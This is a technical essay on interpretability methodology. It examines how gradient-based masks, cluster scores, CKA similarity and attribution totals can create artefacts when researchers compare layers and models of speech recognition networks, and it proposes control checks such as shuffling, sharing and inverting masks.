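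The time axis also complicates comparisons between layers, because a speech profile has an entry for each filter at each time step. In the 2021 network, a snippet covers 206 time steps in the spectrogram and 103 in the output layer, and the target is the logit at the central step. All 206 spectrogram steps can influence this logit, but 102 of the 103 output steps have a gradient of exactly 0. In the layers between, the range of time that can influence the target narrows toward the output. Effective width therefore tends to shrink with depth, unless the number of filters grows fast enough to make up for it.

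Masking correctly removes these moments, because activations there cannot affect the target. An unmasked profile keeps them, along with any random differences they contain. Removing those differences can make a layer's clusters clearer, but the size of this improvement will still vary with depth.

Random differences are largest in small groups, since averaging over few snippets removes less of them. In the 2021 paper, letters had higher silhouette scores than phonemes in all layers except the last two, and scored highest in layer 5. But only "j" stood apart from the other letters in that layer. Random differences may explain the high score, because the network predicted "j" for just 160 of about 330,000 snippets. The researchers suspect that the score is an artefact of this rare group. The phoneme clusters in layer 5 had lower scores but made more sense. One contained nasals such as "n" and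 "ng", and another contained only plosives.

Random differences add up across all neurons that keep a substantial weight, so a rare group's distance from the others also depends on effective width. The same 160 snippets might therefore stand out in one layer but not in the next.

Similar cluster counts can be misleading too. Between layers 4 and 5 of the same network, the number of phoneme clusters stayed the same at the 96th percentile, but 35.4% of phoneme pairs moved into the same cluster or were split up.

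We can correct the overall size of the distances by dividing them by the square root of the sum of *m*². A difference of 1 in every neuron gives a distance of 31.6 in an unmasked layer of 1,000 neurons, but 3.2 with the mask from the earlier example. After the division, both distances are 1. However, the division does not change the silhouette scores.

### Similarity scores between layers

Researchers can also skip the clustering and compute a single similarity score for two layers. A popular choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which first subtracts each neuron's average activation. For each layer, it then makes a table of dot products between all pairs of inputs. A dot product multiplies each neuron's activations on the two inputs and adds up the results, so it is large when both inputs activate the same neurons strongly. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Both tables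 have one row and one column per input, so the layers can have different numbers of neurons.

The standard version of CKA runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated layers don't necessarily score 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 features. For *N* inputs and layers with *P* and *Q* neurons, an approximation they cite can be written as

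CKA of unrelated layers ≈ √(*P* / (*P* + *N* + 1) × *Q* / (*Q* + *N* + 1))

For their test, this gives a score of about 0.07 with 10 features, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. The score approaches 1 if both layers have far more neurons than there are inputs.

The problem comes from the diagonals of the tables, which hold each input's dot product with itself. In a wide random layer, these values are roughly equal and much larger than the other dot products, so any two such layers have similar tables. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the averages to match. It ranges from −1 to 1, and in Murphy and colleagues' test it stayed near 0 regardless of the number of features.

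Murphy and colleagues also showed that the bias can distort comparisons between real layers. They compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity while they looked at the same pictures. Standard CKA with the brain data rose over the layers of both networks, but it also rose when the researchers shuffled the recordings among the pictures. Debiased CKA gave about 0 for the shuffled data, and only it recovered a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas of the brain resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. The scores were small, though, and appeared only for brain scans that measure blood flow, not for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields.

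Masked profiles are especially prone to this bias because each row is a group, and there are usually far fewer groups than neurons. For 60 phonemes and two unrelated random layers with 256 and 2,048 neurons, the approximation gives 0.89.

A mask changes this value predictably. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, and all groups share a mask, the effective width *n* replaces the number of neurons in the formula. A mask that reduces the first layer's effective width from 256 to 10 would lower the score from 0.89 to 0.37. This drop would make two unrelated layers look as if they encoded similar information but used different parts of it.

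Debiasing corrects this for CKA, but Euclidean distances and silhouette scores have no equivalent correction. Debiased CKA also can't be used for a masked output layer when groups are based on the predicted class. Each group's profile has its only nonzero value in a different position, so the dot product between any two groups is 0. Debiasing removes the diagonal, which leaves only zeros, and the score becomes zero divided by zero.

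Debiasing also doesn't remove similarities that come from the targets. If two vowels share many activations and usually lead to the same letter, their masks will probably keep many of the same neurons, which makes their dot product larger than that of two vowels that lead to different letters. This can happen in both layers, which makes their tables more alike. Shuffling the groups in one layer wouldn't reveal this effect, because the shuffled groups no longer have matching targets.

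### Why totals cannot rank layers

A theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler shows why the sum of activation times gradient over a whole layer doesn't work as a measure of the layer's importance.

Suppose that multiplying all activations *a* in a layer by a positive number λ multiplies the target *f* by λ to the power of *k*:

*f*(λ*a*) = λ^k × *f*(*a*)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to λ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum of each activation times the gradient at λ*a*. The right side becomes *k* × λ^(k−1) × *f*(*a*). Setting λ to 1 gives

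sum of (activation × gradient) = *k* × *f*(*a*)

In a ReLU network without biases (constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum), doubling a layer's activations doubles all later activations and the logits. So *k* is 1, and the total equals the target logit in every layer.

In a constructed network with two hidden layers, the activations multiplied by their gradients sum to the same total in each layer. The first layer has activations of 3 and 1. The second has one neuron that computes 3 − 1 = 2 and another that computes 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The logit is twice the second layer's first activation plus its second, or 9. The logit's gradients are 2 and 1 in the second layer, so that layer's total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 9. In the first layer they are 3 and 0, so the total is 3 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 9.

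Most real networks have biases, which can make the totals differ between layers. If the first neuron in the second layer has a bias of 1, its activation rises to 3, and both the logit and the second layer's total rise to 11. The first layer's total stays at 9. The difference of 2 is the bias times its gradient. In general, a layer's total equals the logit minus the contributions of all biases in later layers. A total that grows with depth may therefore mean only that fewer biases remain between the layer and the output.

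Other methods keep every layer's total the same by design. Layer-wise relevance propagation, as Krug describes it, starts with a fixed amount of relevance at the output and distributes it backwards layer by layer, so comparing layer totals would again show nothing about the layers.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the total can be zero. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word, called the residual state, and each layer adds its results to it. Before computing the logits, the network normalises the last residual state, for example by dividing it by its length as a vector. Doubling the state then doesn't change the logits, so *k* is 0 and so is the total, apart from a tiny deviation caused by a constant that prevents division by zero.

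Suppose the last residual state is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8). If the logit is 10 times the first normalised value, it equals 6. Before normalisation, the gradients are 1.28 and −0.96, and multiplying them by the state's values gives 3.84 and −3.84, which add up to 0. After normalisation, the gradients are 10 and 0, and the products add up to 6, even though normalisation only rescaled the state. Adding absolute values also gives different totals, 7.68 before normalisation and 6 after. For earlier residual states, the total generally equals neither 0 nor the logit, because doubling one of these states doubles the state itself but not the results that later layers compute from its normalised version and add to it.

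Constant totals also make it risky to rank neurons from different layers in a single list. If each layer's products add up to the same logit, the average neuron gets eight times as much in a layer of 256 as in a layer of 2,048, so the list may favour narrow layers. The ranking method matters too. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that rankings by attribution and by weight size concentrate at different depths of language models, so they needed control sets of random neurons from the same layers.

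## How does masking affect comparisons between models?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different activations. Their raw profiles then show a difference that has no effect on their outputs. Gradient weighting can remove such a difference, but the min-max mask from the speech studies can also create one.

### Two networks with the same outputs

In a constructed example, network A has a hidden layer of three ReLU neurons. For one input, all three have an activation of 1, and the gradients of the target logit with respect to these activations are 2, 1 and 0.5. Network B is a copy of A with the first neuron's incoming weights and bias multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight divided by 10. ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, so the neuron's activation becomes ten times as large. The smaller outgoing weight cancels this increase, so B gives the same outputs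 as A for every input.

| | Network A | Network B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 1, 1) | (10, 1, 1) | 0.69 |
| Gradients | (2, 1, 0.5) | (0.2, 1, 0.5) | 0.63 |
| Activation times gradient | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, 1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Min-max mask | (1, 0.33, 0) | (0, 1, 0.38) | 0.30 |
| Activation times mask | (1, 0.33, 0) | (0, 1, 0.38) | 0.30 |

Multiplying each activation by its gradient removes the false difference, because the activation grows by the same factor that the gradient shrinks by. Min-max scaling breaks this cancellation by subtracting the smallest gradient. The first neuron has the largest gradient in network A, so A's mask keeps it in full, but the smallest in network B, so B's mask deletes it. After masking, the two networks look less alike than before.

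Dividing each gradient by the largest one, without subtracting anything, gives (1, 0.5, 0.25) for A and (2, 1, 0.5) for B. These are proportional, so their cosine similarity is 1. Min-max scaling would give the same values if the layer had a fourth neuron with a gradient of 0. The smallest average gradient in the speech recogniser is probably close to 0, so this artefact is probably small there. But B's values are still twice A's, and this factor can vary between groups. It is 1 for any group where the rescaled neuron does not have the largest gradient in A, so rescaling a neuron can still change the distances between groups.

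Researchers usually compare two models by their clusters or a similarity score rather than by single neurons, but rescaling a neuron affects these too. The four groups from the discussion of shared masks had the profiles A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 4) and D = (1, 4), which formed the clusters AB and CD. If a second network has the same outputs but ten times the activation in the first neuron, its profiles are (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 4) and (10, 4), which form the clusters AC and BD. The standard CKA score between the two layers is 0.22. Multiplying each profile by its own network's average gradients would make the two sets identical and raise the score to 1.

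Training often limits such differences in scale. Weight decay, a common training penalty, grows with the sum of the squared weights. For a neuron with one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 2, this sum is 5. Weights of 10 and 0.2 have the same effect on the output, but their squares add up to about 100. The smallest sum that keeps this effect is 4, with both weights at about 1.41, so weight decay pushes both networks towards the same scale.

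This argument doesn't apply to the 2021 speech networks, which normalise each filter's values before every convolutional layer by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The next layer therefore receives almost the same numbers whatever the filter's original scale. I expect the filters of two such networks to differ in scale for reasons unrelated to speech.

### Networks that mix their neurons

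Networks with the same outputs can differ by more than the scale of individual neurons. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU, which map an input *x* to *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. A diagonal *Q* rescales neurons, while other matrices mix them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that arranged the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

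Multiplying activations by gradients doesn't correct for mixing. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and the logit is their sum, 3. The products are 2 and 1. A second network could have one neuron for the sum of these activations and another for their difference, giving activations of 3 and 1. Its logit is the first neuron's activation, so the products are 3 and 0.

ReLU makes such mixing harder because it acts on each neuron separately. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if a linear map (plus a constant) converts one network's values into another's in two adjacent layers, every neuron that the task uses must match a single neuron in the other network, up to rescaling. A neuron counts as used if different inputs switch it on and off and the next layer depends on it. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where the neuron switches on, and a linear map can't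 smooth out that kink or move it to other inputs.

Activation times gradient removes exactly the rescaling that this theorem allows if the factor is positive and the later layers use the matched neurons in the same way. The share of neurons that have a match depends on the task and is at least *m*/*d*, where *m* is the smallest number of used neurons that can solve the task and *d* is the layer's width. If a task needs 200 used neurons, the minimum share is 78% in a layer with 256 neurons and about 10% in a layer with 2,048.

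Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for minimal networks on hard tasks. The 2021 speech networks are probably far from minimal. They had hundreds of filters per layer and little training data, and the researchers say the networks generalised poorly.

### Confidence

A model's confidence also affects its gradients if the target is a probability. The gradient of the predicted class's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.0099 at *p* = 0.99. With two classes, the gradient of *p* with respect to any activation is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. An activation with the same effect on that difference in two models can therefore have a gradient about 24 times smaller in the more confident one.

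Scaling the gradients within each group removes any factor that all its inputs share, but confidence usually varies from input to input. In a constructed group, half the snippets are quiet and half are noisy. Neuron 1 affects the logit difference only for quiet snippets and neuron 2 only for noisy ones, with a gradient of 1 in each case. One model has a probability of 0.99 for quiet snippets and 0.6 for noisy ones, and a second model has the reverse:

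| Average gradient | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, both models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability, first model | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Probability, second model | 0.12 | 0.005 |

If the smallest average in the layer is 0 and the largest is 0.12, the first model's mask gives these neurons weights of 0.04 and 1, and the second model's mask gives them weights of 1 and 0.04. Each mask nearly removes the neuron responsible for its model's most confident predictions, although the two models use both neurons in the same way.

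The 2021 speech study used logits as targets, and their gradients do not contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*). Confidence can still affect logit gradients, because doubling all the output weights makes a model more confident and doubles these gradients. But the gradients double for every input, so scaling within groups removes the effect.

### A speech experiment with a partly known answer

Researchers usually don't know how similar two trained networks should be. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* reduces this problem by including networks whose fifth layer should represent phonemes well. The training data came from TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 recordings from 630 speakers. TIMIT includes the timing of every phoneme, so the researchers didn't have to translate letters into phonemes, unlike in the 2018 and 2020 studies.

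They compared three letter recognisers with 12 layers each. The reference network learned to predict letters from the start. For the second, they trained five layers and an output layer to recognise phonemes, replaced that output layer with new layers, and trained only the new layers to predict letters. They call this network "frozen" because its lower five layers no longer changed. For the third, the fine-tuned network, they took the frozen network and continued training all its layers. Phonemes should cluster best in layer 5 of the frozen and fine-tuned networks, and better there than in the reference network.

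The silhouette scores in layer 5, averaged over four thresholds, matched this expectation, at 0.09 for the reference network, 0.15 for the frozen one and 0.16 for the fine-tuned one. However, the largest difference between any two networks was in the output layer, where the pre-training gave no reason to expect one. The reference network scored 0.31 there and the frozen one 0.21.

The ranking also depended on the threshold. At the 87th and 90th percentiles, the reference network scored higher than the two pre-trained ones. The pre-trained networks showed the expected rise from layer 4 to layer 5 only at the two higher percentiles. The reference network's score fell from layer 4 to layer 5, which the researchers consider a coincidence. If they are right, part of the gap in layer 5 is unrelated to phoneme training.

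The clusters at the 96th percentile are hard to interpret. In layer 5, the frozen network had one large cluster of phonemes, while the reference network had several smaller ones, including one with most of the vowels. The researchers take the large cluster as a sign that the frozen network spreads phonemes evenly and distinguishes each one, and the smaller clusters as a sign that the reference network encodes categories of similar sounds. Both readings are plausible, but accepting both would let almost any result count as a good representation. Evenly spread phonemes also can't produce a high silhouette score by themselves, so if the first reading is right, the high score must come from the few phonemes outside the large cluster.

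The study does not report clustering results without the mask, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.09 and 0.15 comes from the activations. The frozen network could have helped answer this because its lower five layers came unchanged from the phoneme recogniser. For the same input, the two networks should have identical raw activations in those layers. Their masked profiles can still differ because one network's target is a letter and the other's is a phoneme. Any such difference would come from the gradients alone, through the mask or the alignment.

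The researchers did test the alignment, but only in networks that predict phonemes, where they could compare the prediction with the annotated sound:

| After alignment | Five layers plus output | Full depth |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phoneme exactly at the centre | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Predicted phoneme within 16 ms | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average error | 26 ms | 37 ms |

No alignment method could have exceeded 93.6%, because some snippets didn't contain the predicted phoneme. The researchers suspect that the deeper network did worse because it had memorised its training data and could predict a sound without focusing on the moment when it occurs. Worse alignment blurs a network's profiles, so two models can have different clusters even if masking affects them equally. The three letter recognisers may also differ in alignment, but the study couldn't measure this because letters don't correspond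 to unique phonemes.

### Letters, phonemes and the rare "j"

When the researchers clustered letters and phonemes in the reference network, phonemes scored higher only in the last two layers. In the 2020 study, they scored higher throughout the deeper layers. The phonemes' lead in the output layer is still surprising, because that layer should separate letters particularly well. The threshold strongly affected the letter scores but hardly changed the phoneme scores.

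The letters' best score, in layer 5, is suspected to be an artefact of the rare letter "j". The rest of that clustering made little sense, with "r" closest to "a", "o" and "u". A single outlier can produce a high score. Suppose, for example, that 25 letters are all 1 apart from each other, and "j" is 5 away from each of them. A threshold between 1 and 5 gives two clusters, one with the 25 letters and one with only "j". Each of the 25 letters has a silhouette score of (5 − 1) / 5, or 0.8, and "j" gets 0 by convention. The average is 0.77, although the 25 letters have no clusters among them. Two models could therefore get very different scores just because one of them rarely predicts a particular letter.

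The phoneme labels may be another problem. The researchers grouped snippets by the phoneme annotated at the centre, but before alignment, the sound at the centre was rarely the one that led to the prediction. For example, snippets that the network labelled "b" seldom had the phoneme "b" there. If the researchers took the labels before alignment, many phoneme groups contained snippets whose gradients related to a different sound. The input-layer profiles of several phonemes show the expected patterns, which suggests that the labels came from the aligned snippets, but the description is unclear on this point.

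### What models encode and what their outputs use

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which compares activations, from functional similarity, which compares outputs. This distinction resembles the one between what a model encodes and what its outputs use. If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. But two models with similar outputs may have quite different representations, so the paper advises against expecting the two kinds of score to correlate.

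Some measures of representational similarity ignore differences in scale without using gradients. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of neurons in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible. It ignores rescaling and mixing, so it would give networks A and B a perfect score. However, if a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, CCA can give a perfect score to unrelated layers. This rules it out for profiles of 60 phonemes in a layer with hundreds of neurons. Klabunde and colleagues also list a measure designed to ignore only the transformations that ReLU allows, which seems better suited to the rescaling problem.

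*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines functional and representational similarity in terms of information instead of geometry. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the task that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same holds for the input. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answers depend only on the input, but functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity. Similarity for a detailed task also guarantees similarity for any coarser version of it, so two layers with the same information about phonemes have the same information about whether a sound is a vowel or a consonant.

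One phoneme can have several spellings and one letter can stand for several phonemes, so neither determines the other. Two recognisers may therefore contain the same information about letters but different information about phonemes. Masks based on letter targets could hide this difference.

Stitching, a common test of functional similarity, feeds one network's activations through a small trainable layer into the upper part of another network. If the combined network works well, the first network's activations contain the information that the upper part of the second needs. Almudévar and Ortega show that researchers need to test both directions, since one layer may contain all the information in the other and more.

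*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) used stitching to show that CKA can fall with almost no loss of function. The researchers stitched an image classifier to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower the CKA score while keeping the classifier accurate. The score dropped below 0.7, and the accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, activations stitched between separately trained networks of a similar type had an average CKA of 0.92. In another experiment, the geometric fit between two networks got worse during training while the stitched network's predictions improved.

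However, stitching doesn't show what the first network uses. Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network trained to recognise everyday objects to one that judges 40 attributes of faces. At the highest layer they tested, the combined network reached 97.0% of the second network's accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer would have reached 87.6%, but the result still suggests that the object network encodes facial details that its own task hardly requires. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) similarly cites successful stitching between networks that rely on different visual cues, and calls the high similarity misleading.

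Masking is unsuitable for comparing everything that models encode, because it deliberately removes information. It is better suited to comparing what their outputs use, since a gradient depends on the rest of the same network. But there is little evidence that it improves comparisons between models. In the GPT-2 experiments with random changes, gradients predicted the effect of a small change better than distance did, but separately trained models may differ by much more.

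### Tests of gradient weighting between models

Csiszárik and colleagues tested whether gradients help to match two networks. They fitted a linear map from one network's activations to the other's by minimizing the squared errors, with weights based on the second network's gradients. If gradients identify the activations that matter, the network stitched together with this map should perform better than one whose map treats all errors equally. They tried gradients of the predicted class's output and of the sum of all outputs, each taken before and after the final nonlinearity. None of the four consistently improved performance. Weighting the errors by the size of the second network's activations did help.

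This result is weaker evidence against gradient masks than it looks. The formulas use signed gradients and subtract the smallest one, so they share the flaw of a signed mask, which gives the most negative gradient a weight of 0. One of the four targets, the sum of the outputs, was probably useless too. If the final nonlinearity was softmax, that sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0 apart from rounding errors. The experiment also covered only one small image classifier with ten layers. A fairer test would use absolute gradients and divide by the largest value.

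Other researchers use gradients with respect to a network's weights. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, proposed comparing models by their activations and gradients together, and they report better results than earlier measures for networks trained on different data sets. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes a weight's gradient as an activation multiplied by the potential influence of the neuron that receives it. In activation times gradient, both factors belong to the same neuron. Using weight gradients doesn't solve the rescaling problem, because the gradient for the weight between the first neuron and the logit is 1 in network A and 10 in network B.

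*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) makes the clearest case for including gradients. It examines whether training on one task will help with another. The gradient for an output layer's weights is the product of the activations and the errors, which are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. Suppose two tasks share all their activations, but one has errors of (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) and the other has errors of (0, 0, 0.4, −0.4). Training on the first task doesn't change the output weights that the second one needs, because the errors affect different outputs, but any measure based only on activations could not distinguish the tasks.

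Sweeney found the same problem in a language model when the prompts stayed fixed and only the label words changed. An activation-based method picked the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that included the errors did so 66.7% of the time. Activation-based methods were competitive when the texts differed naturally, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general.

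In the earlier discussion of clusters, gradients for different targets separated identical activations. That separation was an artefact, because the clusters were supposed to describe the activations. Here the separation is correct, because the question is about tasks, and the tasks differ. For two speech recognisers, it could be either, depending on whether the comparison is about their tasks or about what their layers encode. If one predicts letters and the other phonemes, their masks should differ, but this doesn't show that their layers encode different information about sound.

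The distinction between encoding and use matters less for some networks than for others. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analyse, a hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task if the output weights cancel its effect. Solutions with the smallest possible weights carry no such information, and the similarities between their representations of different inputs depend only on the training data. Two such networks trained on the same data would therefore look alike even without gradient weighting. Braun and colleagues also found that a network needs this kind of task-specific representation to be robust to random changes in its weights, but doesn't need one to be robust to noisy inputs. Their proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear networks gave consistent results.

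## Which checks separate a real difference from an artefact?

No single check separates a real difference from an artefact, but a series of checks that each change only one part of the analysis can narrow down the cause. With stored activations and gradients, a researcher can remove, share, shuffle or invert the mask without running the network again. The other checks need new gradients, outputs or training.

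### Run the analysis with and without the mask

The first step is to repeat the whole analysis without the mask, keeping the same network, recordings, baseline, alignment, distance measure, linkage and threshold rule. The alignment also uses gradients, so dropping it along with the mask would change two things at once.

If the masked and unmasked activations put the same groups in the same clusters, the mask didn't create those clusters. If the clusters differ, the mask caused the difference, but this comparison doesn't show how. The mask may have removed irrelevant activations, rearranged the distances or added differences between gradients.

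A third run can cluster the masks without the activations. If this gives the same clusters as the masked profiles, the clusters may depend little on the activations.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) recommend a similar comparison for attributions in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier (the difference between the input and the baseline) as they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. For an image classifier, the attributions with the multiplier kept much of the picture's structure. Those without it looked random once three layers had random weights, and were only about half as similar to the original explanation.

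In a masked profile, the activations act as the multiplier, so a result can look stable just because the activations are stable. The strength of this effect depends on the data. In a language model that classified film reviews, both versions stopped resembling the original after the first layer. The researchers had added up the scores within each word, which let positive and negative values cancel.

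### Use one mask for both sides

When each group has its own mask, a masked difference consists of a profile term and a mask term. A shared mask removes the mask term. In the earlier example with three neurons, the squared masked distance was 5.92, which is the sum of 2.41 from the squared profile terms, 8.01 from the squared mask terms, and −4.5 from the two terms partly cancelling. If both groups use the average of their two masks, the distance drops from 2.43 to 1.55. Reports should give these numbers next to the masked distance, because they show how much of it comes from gradients.

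A researcher comparing letters and phonemes in the same layer can use one mask for both. To make it, the researcher averages the absolute gradients over all snippets and rescales them once, then applies this mask to every profile. If the letters and phonemes still differ, separate masks can't be the reason. Two separately trained networks can't share a mask because their neurons don't correspond, but all groups within each network can still share one.

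A shared mask can also hide real differences in use. If a neuron has a weight of 1 for one phoneme and 0 for 39 others, its average weight is 0.025, so the shared mask almost deletes it. Using each neuron's largest weight instead would keep it, but at full weight for all 40 phonemes.

### Shuffle the mask

Shuffling the mask reassigns its weights to neurons at random. The layer keeps the same set of weights, and so the same effective width, but a neuron's weight no longer depends on its gradient. If shuffled masks have the same effect as the real one, uneven scaling alone can explain the effect, regardless of which neurons the prediction uses.

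Suppose the silhouette scores of phonemes and letters differ by 0.10 without a mask and by 0.04 with it. A researcher shuffles the mask 999 times. If 300 shuffled masks reduce the gap to 0.04 or less, the real mask's effect is not unusual. If only four do, the real result is among the five most extreme of 1,000, and it probably matters which neurons have the large weights.

Much of a pattern can survive multiplication by random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that when an image was multiplied by random vectors instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the product, especially for images with many zeros.

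Two masked profiles can look very similar even if their masks have nothing in common. If we multiply the same profile by two unrelated masks with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity of the results in a wide layer is about 0.75. This is the squared average weight (0.25) divided by the average squared weight (0.33). If the weights were positive and negative equally often, the similarity would be about 0.

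In a speech recogniser, the shuffle should move whole filters and keep each filter's weights in their original time order. Otherwise, large weights would fall on moments that can't affect the prediction, and even a poor mask would look better than a shuffled one. If the groups have separate masks, every mask needs the same shuffle to preserve the differences between them.

A result that differs from the shuffled ones still doesn't prove that the mask kept the relevant activations. If a neuron's scale is arbitrary, as in the earlier pair of networks with the same outputs, a mask may remove large values for a reason unrelated to speech. Shuffling only among neurons whose activations vary by similar amounts reduces this problem.

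### Change the target

This check keeps the activations and the alignment but computes new gradients, in one version by using the same target for every input. In the earlier row of six evenly spaced inputs, weighting for the predicted class opened a gap in the middle and raised the silhouette score from 0.51 to 0.81. With class 1 as the target for all six, the weighted activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on up to (6, 0). The gap disappears and the score returns to 0.51, so the different targets must have caused the gap.

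The other version assigns the wrong targets on purpose. For example, the vowels of "cat" and "father" usually share the target "a". A researcher could use the score for "a" with one vowel and the score for "t" with the other. If the vowels move far apart, a difference in targets is enough to separate them in this layer. Other pairs of sounds with different targets may then be far apart for the same reason.

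The limitation of a fixed target is that the gradient of the "a" score for a snippet of "t" doesn't show what the network used to recognise "t". *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead combines the gradients of all class scores. A mask could similarly average the absolute gradients over all letters, so that every snippet has the same set of targets. This takes more computation and gives weight to letters that were never likely.

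### Randomise the trained weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones in all layers, in a single layer, or in progressively more layers starting from the output. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. An explanation that hardly changes in these tests is of little use for understanding what the network learned.

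Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heat maps stayed almost the same. Input times gradient gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the sizes of the values still correlated with the original ones, but the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. A mask made from absolute gradients also discards the signs, so it may also seem less sensitive to training than the gradients are.

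For a masked profile, it makes sense to randomise only the layers above the one under study, so that the activations stay the same and only the mask changes. To test layer 9 of the 2020 speech recogniser, for example, a researcher would randomise layers 10 and 11 and keep the original predictions as targets. If the same clusters appear, they don't depend on how the trained upper layers use layer 9. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights as an alternative to drawing new ones, which keeps their sizes realistic.

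*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) criticises these tests, arguing that their results depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the saliency maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, which is correct for the trained network.

They therefore built tasks in which maps from trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted the relevant photograph, while those from an untrained network highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

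Speech has the same problem, because vowels and plosives look different in a spectrogram and even an untrained network may separate them. Phoneme clusters in a network whose weights are all random therefore don't show that the mask is faulty.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test rewards low similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation, and two noisy maps are never similar, so pure noise gets the best possible score. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the test but was clearly better than plain gradients at finding image regions that lowered the class score when blurred. A mask could also pass the test just because it is noisy. To rule this out, a researcher can compute one mask from each half of the recordings and check that the two agree much better than the trained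 and randomised masks do.

An explanation may also stay similar for a valid reason after a layer is randomised. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones.

They also prove that large activations tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large sets of neurons feed the same neuron, and every activation in one set is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the stronger set's total contribution is positive, the weaker set's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. This matters more for activation times gradient than for a mask, which doesn't include the size of the activation directly.

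Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. The same seems true for masks. The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), heat maps looked more similar after randomisation when measured by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes: averaging over repeated samples to reduce noise, and avoiding comparisons between pairs of explanations.

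### Invert the mask

If a mask gives a neuron the weight *m*, its complement gives that neuron the weight 1 − *m*. The masked and complement profiles add up to the original profile, so whatever the mask removes from a neuron's value appears in the complement.

The four constructed groups A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 4) and D = (1, 4) clustered as AB and CD before masking, and as AC and BD under the mask (1, 0.1). The complement of this mask, (0, 0.9), turns the profiles into (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 3.6) and (0, 3.6). The members of each original pair are now identical, so AB and CD get a silhouette score of 1, while AC and BD get −0.5. The activations therefore encoded the difference that the mask hid, but in a neuron that the target hardly used.

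Checking a difference against the complement, the part of the profile that the mask removes, requires both groups to share a mask. If they have separate masks, any difference caused by the masks also appears in the complement, with its sign reversed. For example, two groups can both have a profile entry of 3, with mask weights of 1 and 0.2. Their masked entries are 3 and 0.6, and their complement entries are 0 and 2.4. The groups differ by 2.4 in both the masked profile and the complement, although their activations are the same. A difference that appears in both of these but not in the original profile is therefore a sign of separate masks.

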